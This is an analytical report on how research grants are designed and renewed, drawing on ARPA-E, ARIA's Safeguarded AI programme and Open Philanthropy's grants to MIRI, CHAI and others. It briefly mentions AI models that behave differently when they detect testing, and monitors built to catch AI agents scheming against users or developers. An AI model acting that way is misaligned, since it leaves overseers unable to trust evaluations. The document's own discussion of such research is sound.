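Longer awards would mean fewer renewals, and funders also hope they encourage ambitious research. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) tested this by asking professors at about 150 large US research universities to imagine receiving an unexpected grant. The study randomly varied the grant's size, up to $2 million, and its length, up to ten years. The professors then chose how it would change their work, for example by letting them take more risk, work faster, expand existing projects or move into less familiar areas.

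Tenured professors were more willing to pursue risky projects when offered longer grants, but untenured professors were not. Longer grants made both groups less concerned with speed. Larger grants encouraged professors to expand their existing projects, while smaller ones made them more likely to choose work further from their current topic. Neither size nor length affected how much they would focus on the reliability of their results.

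Making a grant 15% to 30% longer or larger changed the chance that a professor would choose a given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points. The differences in the Howard Hughes comparison were much larger, but that comparison involved much more than the length of a grant. A gate at month twelve of a three-year award cuts the guaranteed period by two thirds, so it might have a correspondingly bigger effect.

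Myers and Tham also asked the professors to choose between money and time. They assumed that a grant of amount A lasting D years has a value to the researcher proportional to

A^γ D^(1−γ),

and estimated γ at about 0.8. A 1% increase in the amount was therefore worth nearly four times as much as a 1% increase in the length. The average professor would give up about $50,000 of the grant to have one more year in which to spend the rest. By the same formula, someone with £1 million for three years would give up about £69,000 for a fourth year.

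The survey asked about hypothetical grants, and professors with tenure already have a salary that does not depend on the next award. For a researcher at a small non-profit, the grant may fund the whole job. A longer grant would then provide both more time and job security, which each seemed to encourage risk-taking in the survey, so its effect could be larger. The effect could also be smaller if the researcher still had to impress a future employer when the grant ended.

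Myers and Tham think that the design of a grant affects who applies more than it affects what the winners do. If so, a study of grantees could easily miss a gate's effect on applicants. DARPA, the US defence research agency on which Congress modelled ARPA-E, is a suggestive case. Azoulay and colleagues recount that its director from 2001 to 2008 made more use of go/no-go milestones, and that the share of its funding that went to academic researchers fell by half in the same period. The agency was also moving towards more applied work, so the milestones may have had little to do with the fall.

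### Conditions that AI safety research shares

Measurable technical targets made ARPA-E's reviews possible. One of its programmes, for example, sought ways of storing electricity that could cost $100 per kilowatt-hour, which gave every team a number to work towards. Azoulay and colleagues say that this style of management needs quantifiable goals and smaller goals along the way. They doubt that it would suit a programme to revolutionise our understanding of the human brain, because there is no practical way to measure that understanding. AI safety research has some measurable targets, such as making a monitoring tool cheaper to run without letting it miss more failures. Measuring whether a method would control a system that doesn't exist yet is more like measuring understanding of the brain. Some AI models also perform differently when they can tell that they are being tested, a problem that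 doesn't arise with batteries.

ARPA-E also has a large expert staff. It has about 15 programme directors and a budget of about $280 million a year, and its projects typically last two to three years. On those figures, each director would oversee around twenty projects at a time, with help from technical contractors. At that ratio, the Alignment Project's 60 grants would need three people working full-time. The AI Security Institute has enough specialists to do this, if it can spare them from their own research. A small foundation with one or two grants officers would struggle to do the same, and would do better to pay an outside expert for one careful review.

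The condition that AI safety shares least is follow-on funding from the market. Howell's firms could take a prototype to venture capitalists, who had their own reasons to judge it carefully. Even in energy, this route is unreliable. Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues followed 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 in *Patenting and Business Outcomes for Cleantech Startups*. These start-ups patented more than every comparison group and did better in business than rejected applicants, but no better in business than other clean-energy start-ups. A team that has developed a way to detect hidden abilities in AI models may have only a few AI companies as possible customers.

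Other funders can do some of what investors do. Another office in the Department of Energy looked at the results of 15 ARPA-E projects on carbon capture and chose to fund three of them. An AI safety team could likewise use a first-year prototype to attract other funders, provided that it can show them the results and that they judge the work independently.

AI safety research shares the conditions that made funding gaps harmful. Many teams are small, employ people early in their careers and have little money in reserve. Their staff may find other work more easily than biologists do, but that would help them and not the project. A three-person team that depends on one renewable award resembles the laboratories that lost people while waiting for a renewal the funder had already approved, whereas an organisation with several independent funders, such as FAR.AI, is more like a laboratory with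 several R01 grants.

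## Go/no-go points and a cancelled phase in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Like ARPA-E, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gives its programme directors a lot of freedom to choose projects and to change or stop them later. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. The original aim was to use powerful AI systems without having to trust them. Experts would build a mathematical model of a system such as an electricity grid and state which outcomes were unsafe. An AI system would then design a way to run the grid, together with a proof of safety that a much simpler program could check. ARIA split the programme into tools for building the models and checking the proofs, machine learning to adapt AI systems to the work, and applications in particular industries.

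### A first-year test of requirements and early designs

In its 2025 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA offered £14.2 million to between three and six software teams. Some would spend 27 months on the backend, which stores the models and checks the proofs, and others 30 months on the user interfaces. ARIA awards the money for the whole period, but makes a go/no-go decision on each team after 12 months.

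At that point ARIA judges a backend team on how thoroughly it has gathered and defined the requirements for the software. An interface team must show that it can identify, design and test a small set of interfaces. Teams that pass go on to build the rest, possibly on a larger scale.

Each team also sends ARIA a short quarterly report on its progress and actual costs, and longer reports for a few important milestones. Applicants draft the milestones and then revise them with ARIA. ARIA and a team may agree on further milestones as the programme's priorities change.

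ARIA can let a project continue, change its direction, or close it. It intends to close a project only if it can see no viable way forward, which is a much easier test for a project to pass than whether the remaining money would do more good elsewhere. If the teams spend evenly, they will have used about £6 million by the decision, leaving about £8 million. The amount left will probably be larger, because ARIA expected some teams to be hiring during the early months.

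The first-year test can't show whether the finished software works. According to the timetable in *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's April 2025 call for machine-learning teams, the programme's theorists would finish specifying the mathematical language in September 2026. The software teams were due to start in June 2025, so their go/no-go decision would come about three months before the backend teams had a complete language to implement.

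A team that can't work out what its users need will probably build the wrong thing, so the test can catch some failures early. But a competent team could write excellent requirements and later find that its software checks proofs too slowly to be useful. Most projects that eventually succeed will probably pass this test, but so will many that fail. The interface test is probably more informative, because other teams in the programme can try the early designs and say whether they help.

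ARIA does not appear to have published what it decided in mid-2026. In May, the programme's new director, Nora Ammann, wrote in her revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the tools were fully funded. The same month, Vilkinsons (2026), in a document also titled *Safeguarded AI*, reported that the software company HASH was leading the programme's research on interaction between people and AI. Both documents date from shortly before the decision was due, so they don't show how many teams passed or whether ARIA made any of them change direction.

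### Up to five proposals for one award

ARIA planned to give £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, to a single organisation for the machine-learning work. It first offered £1 million in total to up to five teams, each with the equivalent of one or two full-time people. The teams would spend three and a half months writing proposals for the £18 million award. ARIA hoped this first phase would produce better proposals and make the second less risky.

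| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| 2 April 2025 | Phase 1 opens |
| 30 April 2025 | Phase 1 applications close |
| 30 May 2025 | Phase 1 applicants learn the result |
| 25 June 2025 | Phase 2 opens, including to teams without a Phase 1 grant |
| 1 October 2025 | Phase 2 applications close |
| November or December 2025 | ARIA chooses one team, or none |
| Early 2026 to end of 2027 | The chosen team does the work |

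The Phase 1 teams were paid to plan, so they had no experimental results for ARIA to review. They could discuss their thinking at least twice with programme director David "davidad" Dalrymple and scientific director Yoshua Bengio.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the June call for Phase 2, sets out the rules for the large award. Applicants could write up to 50 pages, including up to 40 on the organisation that would do the research. ARIA expected the work to produce AI capabilities that people could misuse, so it wanted a British non-profit with strong security and an independent board. A company or university could not host the work directly but could set up a separate non-profit to do so.

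Each applicant also had to show that other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million, or 20% of ARIA's award, if ARIA chose that applicant. These promises gave ARIA a second opinion on the applicants, but they were weaker evidence than money the funders had already spent. The funders would lose nothing if ARIA rejected an applicant, and could rely on ARIA's judgement if it chose one.

ARIA never made the award. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple said every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, showed the same pattern across the last four or five models. He now expected general AI progress to provide many of the capabilities the programme needed, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable than when the programme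 began.

Dalrymple had already thought it "more likely than not" that he would choose no team. He still expected to complete the selection, because it had not occurred to him that he could abandon it so close to the application deadline. When he mentioned his doubts to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

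### News from outside the projects

ARIA did not indicate that anything in the proposals had caused the cancellation. Dalrymple may have formed a low opinion of some teams when he met them, which could have added to his doubt that any would win. But the reason he gave would have applied to an excellent team too.

A go/no-go point can be useful even if it doesn't help funders predict which projects will succeed, because news from outside the programme can change how valuable success would be.

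Suppose a new capability would be worth V to the funder. A team has a chance p of developing it, and there is a chance g that general progress will provide it anyway. If these chances are independent, paying the team C gives an expected gain of

p(1 − g)V − C.

With C = £18 million, V = £100 million and p = 30%, the award is worth £12 million more than it costs if general progress will not provide the capability. That gain falls to zero when g reaches 40%, even though the team is just as good.

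Better AI may also help the team, since the team builds on the leading models. If p doubles to 60% while g rises to 80%, a reviewer who checked only whether the team was on track would report good progress, even though the team's work would be worth only £12 million, £6 million less than it costs.

Suppose that in April the funder thinks g is equally likely to be 0 or 80% by the autumn, while p stays at 30%. If it commits the £18 million immediately, it breaks even on average. If it waits, it can make the award only if g is 0, for an average gain of £6 million, even if it learns nothing from the proposals.

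ARIA could have had the same benefit without Phase 1 by waiting until the autumn to choose a team. Phase 1 gave teams time to plan during the wait, but ARIA saved money because it had not yet committed the £18 million. But waiting also carried the risk that general progress would not arrive, and because the programme had to end in 2027, each month before the award left one month less for research.

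ARIA would have found it harder to cancel the phase a year later. By November 2026 the chosen organisation would have had a board, employees and other funders, and would have spent over £8 million if it spent evenly. ARIA planned technical milestones and quarterly reports for the award but announced no go/no-go point. ARIA could still have tried to save the remaining money, nearly £10 million, but it would have had to dismantle an organisation it had asked people to create.

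The METR data was fairly indirect evidence. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, whereas the programme needed mathematical models of physical systems and proofs about them. An AI system might improve quickly at programming but more slowly at modelling a hospital or an electricity grid. Dalrymple's decision is easier to defend because he relied on evidence from several successive AI models, and because ARIA could return to the idea if general progress fell short.

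ARIA could act quickly because it hadn't promised to choose anybody. It had warned in its first call that it might fund no team if it had confidence in none of them. But applicants might not have expected it to stop because of progress elsewhere. ARIA didn't pay applicants without a Phase 1 grant to prepare their long proposals, and every applicant had to find other funders willing to commit millions. A stop like this also gives researchers no reason to work harder, since they couldn't have prevented it.

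ARIA had scheduled a choice between teams, and the question of whether anyone should do the work came up in conversation. Funders could ask that question first at every gate, and also when outside news arrives between gates. The answer will often be the same for every project in an area, so one discussion can cover them all.

The cancellation also left the software teams without one of their main intended users, the machine-learning team, before the go/no-go decision. Under the original timetable, the machine-learning team would have approved the software teams' requirements in May 2026, just before that decision. ARIA had also planned to judge the finished backend partly on whether it met the machine-learning team's needs. A software team that had carefully collected the original requirements might have been less useful to the new programme than one that had guessed where AI was heading.

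### Milestones that general progress overtakes

A milestone usually describes something that is difficult for AI when the funder and the team agree on it. Suppose a team is training AI to turn engineers' descriptions of machines into mathematical models. At the start, ordinary AI tools get 20 out of 100 test descriptions right, and the team promises to reach 50 by month 12. It reaches 55, so it passes the milestone regardless of how much ordinary tools have improved. If anyone can now buy a tool that scores 60, the funder has paid for a year's work that it could have had by waiting, but if the best ordinary tool scores only 25, the team has done very well.

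ARIA asked applicants to propose measurements for each technical objective and to test off-the-shelf tools on them before starting. Applicants also had to forecast how the measurements would change over two years, allowing for both their own work and general improvements in AI. ARIA told them to assume that AI progress would not slow down. It also asked how they would use increasingly automated AI research to speed up their own work.

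In the example, the team might forecast a final score of 70, with ordinary tools reaching 50 on their own. Its work would then add 20 points, although the score would have risen by 50. Applicants have a reason to forecast slow progress from everyone else, because it makes their own contribution look larger. The funder can reduce this bias by using its own forecast of general progress for every application.

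Either forecast could be badly wrong, as Dalrymple's expectations were for a year, but having it in writing helps the funder notice the error. If ordinary tools reach 50 in month 6 instead of month 24, the funder has a reason to review the project immediately, even if the agreed gate is still six months away. At the gate, the funder can test the latest ordinary tools alongside the team's.

A funder should be careful about paying the team according to the difference between the two scores, since a good team can lose money when a large company releases a better model. The difference is useful for deciding what to fund next. The team's own score, together with how it did the work, is a fairer guide to whether it deserves another grant.

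General progress can also make a milestone pointless without making it easier, as happened with the programme's applications work. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams in the first phase of this work, including one developing ways to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British grid. ARIA had planned to narrow the applications to two to four areas in July 2026 and build full products for those.

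ARIA explains on the programme's main web page, *Safeguarded AI*, why it dropped the planned second phase. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to give people access to powerful AI than a general chat service. The plan relied on the hypothesis that companies might keep their riskiest models off the open market, which ARIA concluded AI progress had proved false. Meeting every technical milestone in the electricity project would not have changed this.

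ARIA let all the first-phase applications projects run to their planned end. It used outside news to decide what kind of work to fund next, but considered short extensions for a few teams based on their exceptional progress. This seems sensible, although a team that had counted on the larger second phase lost its most obvious source of money.

If either problem made the milestone irrelevant for the imagined team studying hidden abilities, the team should be able to report that instead of having to pretend the milestone still mattered.

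### Where the money went

ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools, more than the £14.2 million it had originally offered the software and interface teams, though the tools also include theory and research on how society should govern the technology. When Ammann took over as director, before she published the new thesis, ARIA said that the existing tool teams' contracts, funding and objectives had not changed, so the extra money presumably paid for additional work.

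Ammann gave the speed of AI progress as the reason for moving the money. The thesis also changed the programme's wider purpose. ARIA had hoped for international agreement that powerful AI should operate only through systems that check its safety. Ammann thought timely agreement had become less likely, and wanted to focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. She planned to keep revising what counted as an ambitious target.

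ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects published that May, builds these revisions into the awards. ARIA planned to fund three to six "Blue Teams" at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each for 10 to 15 months. These teams would use AI to write important security software and prove that it had certain properties. A separate "Red Team", costing £2 million to £3 million, would try to break what the Blue Teams built.

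The teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a piece of software, then the Red Team attacks it for a week. In the last week, the teams study the results and choose a new target with ARIA. Applicants describe their first target in detail but need only suggest what might follow. ARIA says team quality is central to its choice of applicants because the targets will change.

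This field has good reasons for short cycles. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. In a 2025 benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, which ARIA cites, off-the-shelf language models produced verified programs for 82% of tasks in one programming language but only 27% in another. A target that seems ambitious when it is set could become routine within months in the first language and still be very difficult in the second.

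At £3 million over 15 months, a team spends a little under £400,000 in each cycle. If general progress overtakes the team's target, the team can change direction before spending much more than that. The researchers don't have to worry that changing direction will end their jobs, because the cycle is meant for choosing the next target, not for deciding whether to keep paying the team. ARIA has said it may offer more money to a team whose work is ready for wider use.

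Review and retargeting take one week in eight, or about £375,000 of a £3 million award, and the Red Team costs several hundred thousand pounds more for each team it tests. This work informs ARIA and also contributes to the software itself, because finding weaknesses is part of making software secure.

Eight-week cycles would suit a five-year research question much less well, because such a question has no test as quick as a proof checker or as clear as a successful attack. A team might choose small questions it could answer in six weeks. Ammann keeps the programme's long-term bets in the theory and infrastructure work, outside these cycles.

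It is too early to tell how well the cycles work. ARIA planned to start the first projects on 1 September 2026, but a later version of its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, still says that the successful teams will be announced in the coming months. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, the next group of Blue Team applicants has until 31 October to apply and should hear by the end of November, and ARIA may again decide to fund none of them.

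## What renewal decisions have revealed about AI safety research

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has a longer record than ARIA. It has been renewing AI safety grants since 2017 and has published its reasons for some of them, which gives outsiders a rare chance to compare what a funder knew at renewal with what it knew at the start. The most detailed account is about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit founded in 2000 to prepare for AI that surpasses human intelligence.

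### MIRI's first grant and its renewal

In 2016 MIRI worked mainly on "agent foundations", mathematical research on how to design AI systems that reason reliably. Open Philanthropy considered giving it $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. Because the work was unusually hard to judge, the funder asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed the ones that had been written up. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the whole agenda.

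With one exception, the reviewers found MIRI's work non-trivial but unimpressive. The advisers compared its total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also doubted that solving the problems it addressed would do much to reduce the risks from AI, especially if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year.

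Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving anything had little to do with the five results. It was unsure of its own assessment, credited MIRI with drawing attention to the alignment problem early, and hoped the grant would bring more researchers into the field. It also wanted to compensate MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy said there was a strong chance of renewal the next year, and MIRI (2016) repeated this when it announced the grant, so MIRI had little reason to fear losing the funding at the end of the year.

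Before the reviews, MIRI predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, good and bad research were about equally likely to pass, so the poor reviews should hardly have changed the funder's opinion of the research. The prediction was convenient for MIRI, but the funder published it and admitted that it saw no compelling alternative to the reviews.

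The fifth result was "logical induction", a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential, so only Dewey and one adviser assessed it, after a presentation.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, a large part of the reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine-learning researcher interested in AI safety. The funder had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's research. It was still sceptical overall because of its advisers' opinions, but it now had a better argument that the research might prove extremely valuable. It had also made more AI safety grants by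 then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement of MIRI's approach.

MIRI had obtained this result before it received the first grant, so the review that mattered most at renewal was not evidence of what the team had done with the $500,000. The year gave MIRI time to publish the result and Open Philanthropy time to find someone qualified to review it. Open Philanthropy could have learned the same thing by waiting before asking for the review, and MIRI would have survived the wait because it had more than a year's spending in reserve.

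How much one enthusiastic review should count depends on how many experts the funder asked. Suppose that one expert in five would be very enthusiastic about excellent theoretical work, and one in twenty about mediocre work. If the funder asks one expert, an enthusiastic review favours "excellent" by four to one. If it asks ten and at least one is enthusiastic, the ratio falls to about 2.2 to one, because mediocre work would get at least one enthusiastic review 40% of the time. Open Philanthropy didn't say how many people it had asked, and its criteria for a good reviewer were demanding, so the review may deserve more weight than this.

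By starting small, the funder spent $1 million less in the first year than it would have under the larger award it had considered. After the renewal, it paid $1.25 million a year, not far below the annual amount it had turned down.

### What happened to the research

Open Philanthropy gave no new reasons based on MIRI's work for its next two awards. In 2019 it gave MIRI $2,652,500 over two years, on top of the existing grant. It saw the arguments for and against much as before, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. The 2020 award was $7,703,750 over two years. Most of it came from the foundation Good Ventures, whose page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the same explanation for the award. MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy's support, including the rest of the 2019 grant, to cover roughly 60% of its budget.

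Ten months after the 2020 award, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the research its leaders had been most excited about had "largely failed". MIRI had started this work in 2017 and kept most of it secret. The aim was to build a new foundation for AI that did not depend on today's machine-learning methods. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, couldn't say whether the team had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work.

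A yearly renewal decision would probably not have caught this failure much sooner. In December 2019, MIRI still thought it was making steady progress, though it was disappointed with the concrete results. The logical induction review would not have helped either, because it concerned the older agenda. The grants were for general support, so MIRI could spend most of its effort on research the reviewers had never seen.

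The organisation has also since changed its purpose. MIRI (2025) dates the end of its focus on technical research to about 2022, when it turned to warning the public about the race to build superintelligent AI. In 2024 MIRI didn't know how many of its former research funders would support the new work. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety funder, gave $1.6 million to match smaller donations. These donors were supporting the new work, so the amounts don't show that the agent foundations research had proved its worth.

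### Five years without a gate at Berkeley

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy also committed $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Its leader, Stuart Russell, co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Open Philanthropy wanted an academic centre to help establish AI safety as a field, and thought long-term support would make it easier for Russell to recruit.

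When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy recorded a forecast that gave a 50% chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of the funder's technical advisers would think CHAI had a reasonably good reputation. The forecast gave the funder a date to review the centre without putting anyone's salary at risk.

Open Philanthropy also added money before the five years were over. It gave CHAI $200,000 over two years for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. It also provided $705,000 through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that hired machine-learning researchers to work with CHAI. A funder that makes a single long award can therefore still add money in response to good news or a new need, and gives up only the power to reduce or stop the original grant.

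For the renewal, Open Philanthropy committed $11,955,246 over another five years, more than twice the original amount. In its short public explanation, it said the money would let CHAI expand its research and student training, but didn't mention what the centre had discovered in the first five years or whether the forecast had come true. The funder had known the centre's leaders for years and presumably had better reasons than it published, but outsiders can't use the renewal to judge whether a gate in 2018 would have been useful.

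### Grants that ended and one that grew

Open Philanthropy has said even less about why it ended some other grants. In November 2022 it gave $5,160,000 to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research, field-building and advocacy. It gave another $4,025,729 in April 2023 and a final $1,866,559 six months later. *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant October 2023* describes the last grant as about one year of operating support, which is generous compared with the six weeks' notice in the British government's Alignment Project agreement. But Open Philanthropy gave no reason for leaving, so other funders can't tell whether it had doubts about the research, disagreed with the advocacy, or thought the centre could raise money elsewhere.

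Open Philanthropy said it closed its programme for university AI safety groups because it generally prefers to hand small-grant programmes to other organisations, and it thought Kairos, which supports such groups, now had a strong enough team and record to take over. The closure didn't mean that the student groups had done badly.

Donors can also leave a whole area at once. According to *An update from Good Ventures*, the foundation decided to drop a handful of causes that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. Losing this money did not mean that a grantee's work was poor.

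FAR.AI, a research organisation with several principal supporters, received one of the largest recent renewals. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, which reproduces the funder's description, records a grant of $28,675,000 over three years in September 2025 to expand the technical research team and start a fellowship programme and a governance team. The same funder had last supported FAR.AI five months earlier, in April. That is very little time to produce new research results, so the funder was probably relying on the team's longer record and its plans.

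The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, twice supported Ought, a non-profit trying to put alignment ideas into practice. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 Grant Decision* announced the second grant, of $50,000, and said the reasoning was "largely the same" as in the previous round. It added only that Ought relied on two sources for almost all its money and was trying to find more.

The table sorts the new information in the published explanations. A dash means that the funder gave none.

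| Decision | Research results | Facts about the team | Changes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2017 | Very positive review of logical induction | — | Funder had made more grants in the field |
| MIRI, 2019 and 2020 | — | — | — |
| CHAI renewal | — | Plans to expand | — |
| Ought, 2019 | — | Trying to find more funders | — |
| Center for AI Safety, exit | — | — | — |
| University groups, handover | — | Kairos's staff and record | Kairos could now take over |
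| FAR.AI, 2025 | — | Plans for new teams | — |

Only one of these decisions cites a research result, and that result predated the first grant. The published reasons probably understate how much funders learn about people. A grants officer may know that a director hires badly or ignores criticism, but will rarely say so publicly. The 2016 MIRI page was unusually frank. It included complaints that the organisation communicated undiplomatically and had little contact with mainstream academia, and MIRI's staff had read it before publication.

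### Looking back at 23 small grants

Funders could learn more about their renewal decisions by checking old grants, including those they did not renew. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021) did this for two of the fund's rounds, at least two years after the awards. He searched for each grantee on Google and on two forums where people discuss AI safety and effective altruism, and compared what he found with what the grant was for. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

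| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If the six grants with unknown outcomes had also done so, the figure would be 74%. The share of money that went to successful grants has a wider range, from 41% to 76%, because the grants with unknown outcomes were larger on average. Sempere put the success rate at 30% to 40% and found it a little disappointing, though he thought it might be about right for a fund that takes risks.

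One of Sempere's examples is Robert Miles, who received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos had been getting about 20,000 views each, and the nine he made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but said its value depended mostly on whether the videos led anyone to do research, give money or change society in some other way, which two years of viewing figures had not shown.

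Another grant, of $50,000, helped keep a community centre in Moscow open until 2020, after which it supported itself. Sempere judged the grant to have been as successful as expected, although the case for the centre's impact looked about the same as it had three years earlier.

Sempere did the ratings alone and fairly quickly. He kept most of them private to avoid hurting people who had taken reasonable risks, so nobody else can check them. He judged each grant against what he thought it should have achieved, which meant an easy project that went to plan could score higher than an ambitious one that partly worked. The fund also changed a good deal after 2019. It is now in a transitional period, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*, and has not published a report on its grants for a long time.

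The six unknown grants are the most relevant to staged funding. Sempere was at first inclined to treat a lack of public information as a sign of failure. When he followed up on some of the grants, he found that grantees had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to understand. The fund would have learned about this work from a short compulsory report or a phone call.

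### When useful evidence arrives

Some kinds of AI safety work produce evidence faster than others. Model evaluations, which measure what AI systems can do or tend to do, are among the fastest, as are many experiments in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. A team can train a small model, test an idea and find out within weeks that it was wrong.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total from a fund backed by AI companies and philanthropists. One recipient, Apollo Research, is building monitors to detect AI agents that scheme against their users or developers. The fund's original manager announced its own closure in 2025, and the Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly scoped projects.

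For the imagined team studying hidden abilities, a realistic milestone at month twelve would be a test on 20 small models trained by someone outside the team, ten with a hidden ability and ten without. The team would pass if its method flagged at least eight of the first ten and no more than two of the others. Without the second group, a method that flagged every model would get a perfect score. A method that guessed at random would pass only about 0.3% of the time.

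Passing would show that the method can find abilities that somebody has deliberately hidden in small models, including models the team has not seen. It would not answer the five-year question.

Field-building, which means bringing people and institutions into AI safety, quickly produces evidence of activity. By early 2017, the programme that the Future of Life Institute had started in 2015 had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy thought that four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, but it was unsure how large the wider benefits were or how much its own funding had contributed to them. Evidence about people's careers takes longer to appear. AI Safety Camp, a training programme built around collaborative research projects, reports that projects started there later received $1.4 million in grants. Other funders therefore saw value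 in the projects, though some of the participants might have entered the field anyway.

Suppose a funder supports a fellowship for 30 people. A sensible milestone would be for 12 of them to be working in AI safety two years after they finish. The funder would also track 30 applicants who narrowly missed a place. If 12 fellows and eight of those applicants are in the field by then, the fellowship may have added about four people. Meeting the milestone would show that the organisers can choose people who stay in AI safety. It wouldn't show that the fellowship caused them to stay, because with groups this small a difference of four could easily be chance, and it wouldn't show whether their research is any good. A renewal decision at month twelve would come before any of these results, though the funder could still notice if the organisers had failed to fill the places.

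Theoretical research progresses more slowly and much less regularly. MIRI's leaders took at least three years to lose confidence in the approach they began in 2017. A theoretical team may have no results for two years and then solve its problem in a month, or it may steadily prove theorems that nobody needs.

A realistic milestone for theory would be a written solution, by month 18, to a problem the team had named at the start. Two specialists chosen by the funder would check that the solution was correct and new. If it passed, the funder would know that the team could do difficult mathematics and had chosen a problem it could solve. The specialists couldn't tell from the proof whether the solution would help anyone build a safe AI system, because that depends partly on how people build AI in future. A team that missed the date might have chosen a harder problem. For this kind of work, the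 funder would do better to use the review to discuss the research than to decide whether to keep paying for it.

### A gate compared with a fresh application

Staged funding is meant to give a funder useful information that a single award would not. But a single award is rarely the last contact between a team and its funder. The imagined team with £1 million for three years would probably apply for more money around month 30, and the funder would then look closely at everything it had done. A gate at month twelve should therefore be compared with an ungated award and the new application that follows it.

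A gate can bring information earlier, mostly by giving people a deadline for collecting it. In 2016 Open Philanthropy planned to reassess MIRI more thoroughly two years later. But it made a three-year award after only one year, and its 2019 grant page doesn't mention any reassessment. Without a decision to make, a busy funder can easily postpone a review. CHAI's funder, however, made a specific forecast with a date, without a gate. A funder that reliably follows up on its forecasts could have most of the early information under either kind of award.

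Gates are less useful for uncovering information that would otherwise stay hidden, because a team seeking its next grant already has a reason to share confidential results. MIRI, for example, showed Open Philanthropy its unpublished work on logical induction because it was applying for a grant. A gate leads the team to share its results at month 12 instead of month 30, but it may also make the team less honest, since a team that admits a problem can lose the funding for its existing salaries.

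A gate clearly gives the funder the right to stop a project early. Suppose a funder backs ten three-year projects at £1 million each, and a review at month twelve correctly stops one, perhaps because the team could not hire anyone. The funder saves about £700,000, or 7% of its £10 million. ARPA-E stopped slightly fewer than one in ten of its projects. Suppose the other nine projects are each worth about what they cost. The gate would cancel out the saving if it made each of them 8% less valuable, for instance because a strong candidate wanted more than one year of guaranteed salary. If the nine were worth several times their cost, a loss of 2% or 3% would cancel it out.

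The arithmetic favours a gate much more when events outside the project may change its value. ARIA, for example, cancelled its £18 million machine-learning award before choosing a team. If the same news had come at month 30, most of the money would already have been spent. When the second stage costs far more than the first, a small award followed by a fresh application serves almost the same purpose as a gate, as it did for MIRI, provided there is a funder to apply to.

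Teams now have more choice of funders. The funder bulletin describes Lightcone Commons, which plans four rounds a year, and Manifund, which can make a grant within days. But Coefficient Giving usually finds grants through its own research rather than applications, so a team that finishes a three-year award may depend on a particular grants officer thinking to call.

### Visible output, agreement and trust

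An unkind reading of these histories is that funders renew grants to people who produce visible work and agree with them. Miles's viewing figures were easy to count, while a theorist with only unfinished proofs might have ended up among Sempere's unknowns. Open Philanthropy listed MIRI's shared values among its reasons for both the first grant and the renewal. The adviser most optimistic about MIRI's research had thought about the subject the longest and had possibly worked with its researchers before. FAR.AI, which regrants $12 million from Open Philanthropy to other researchers, says in *Grantmaking* that it considers only people nominated by experts because it has limited capacity to evaluate applications, so a good researcher whom no expert knows cannot get even a first grant from it.

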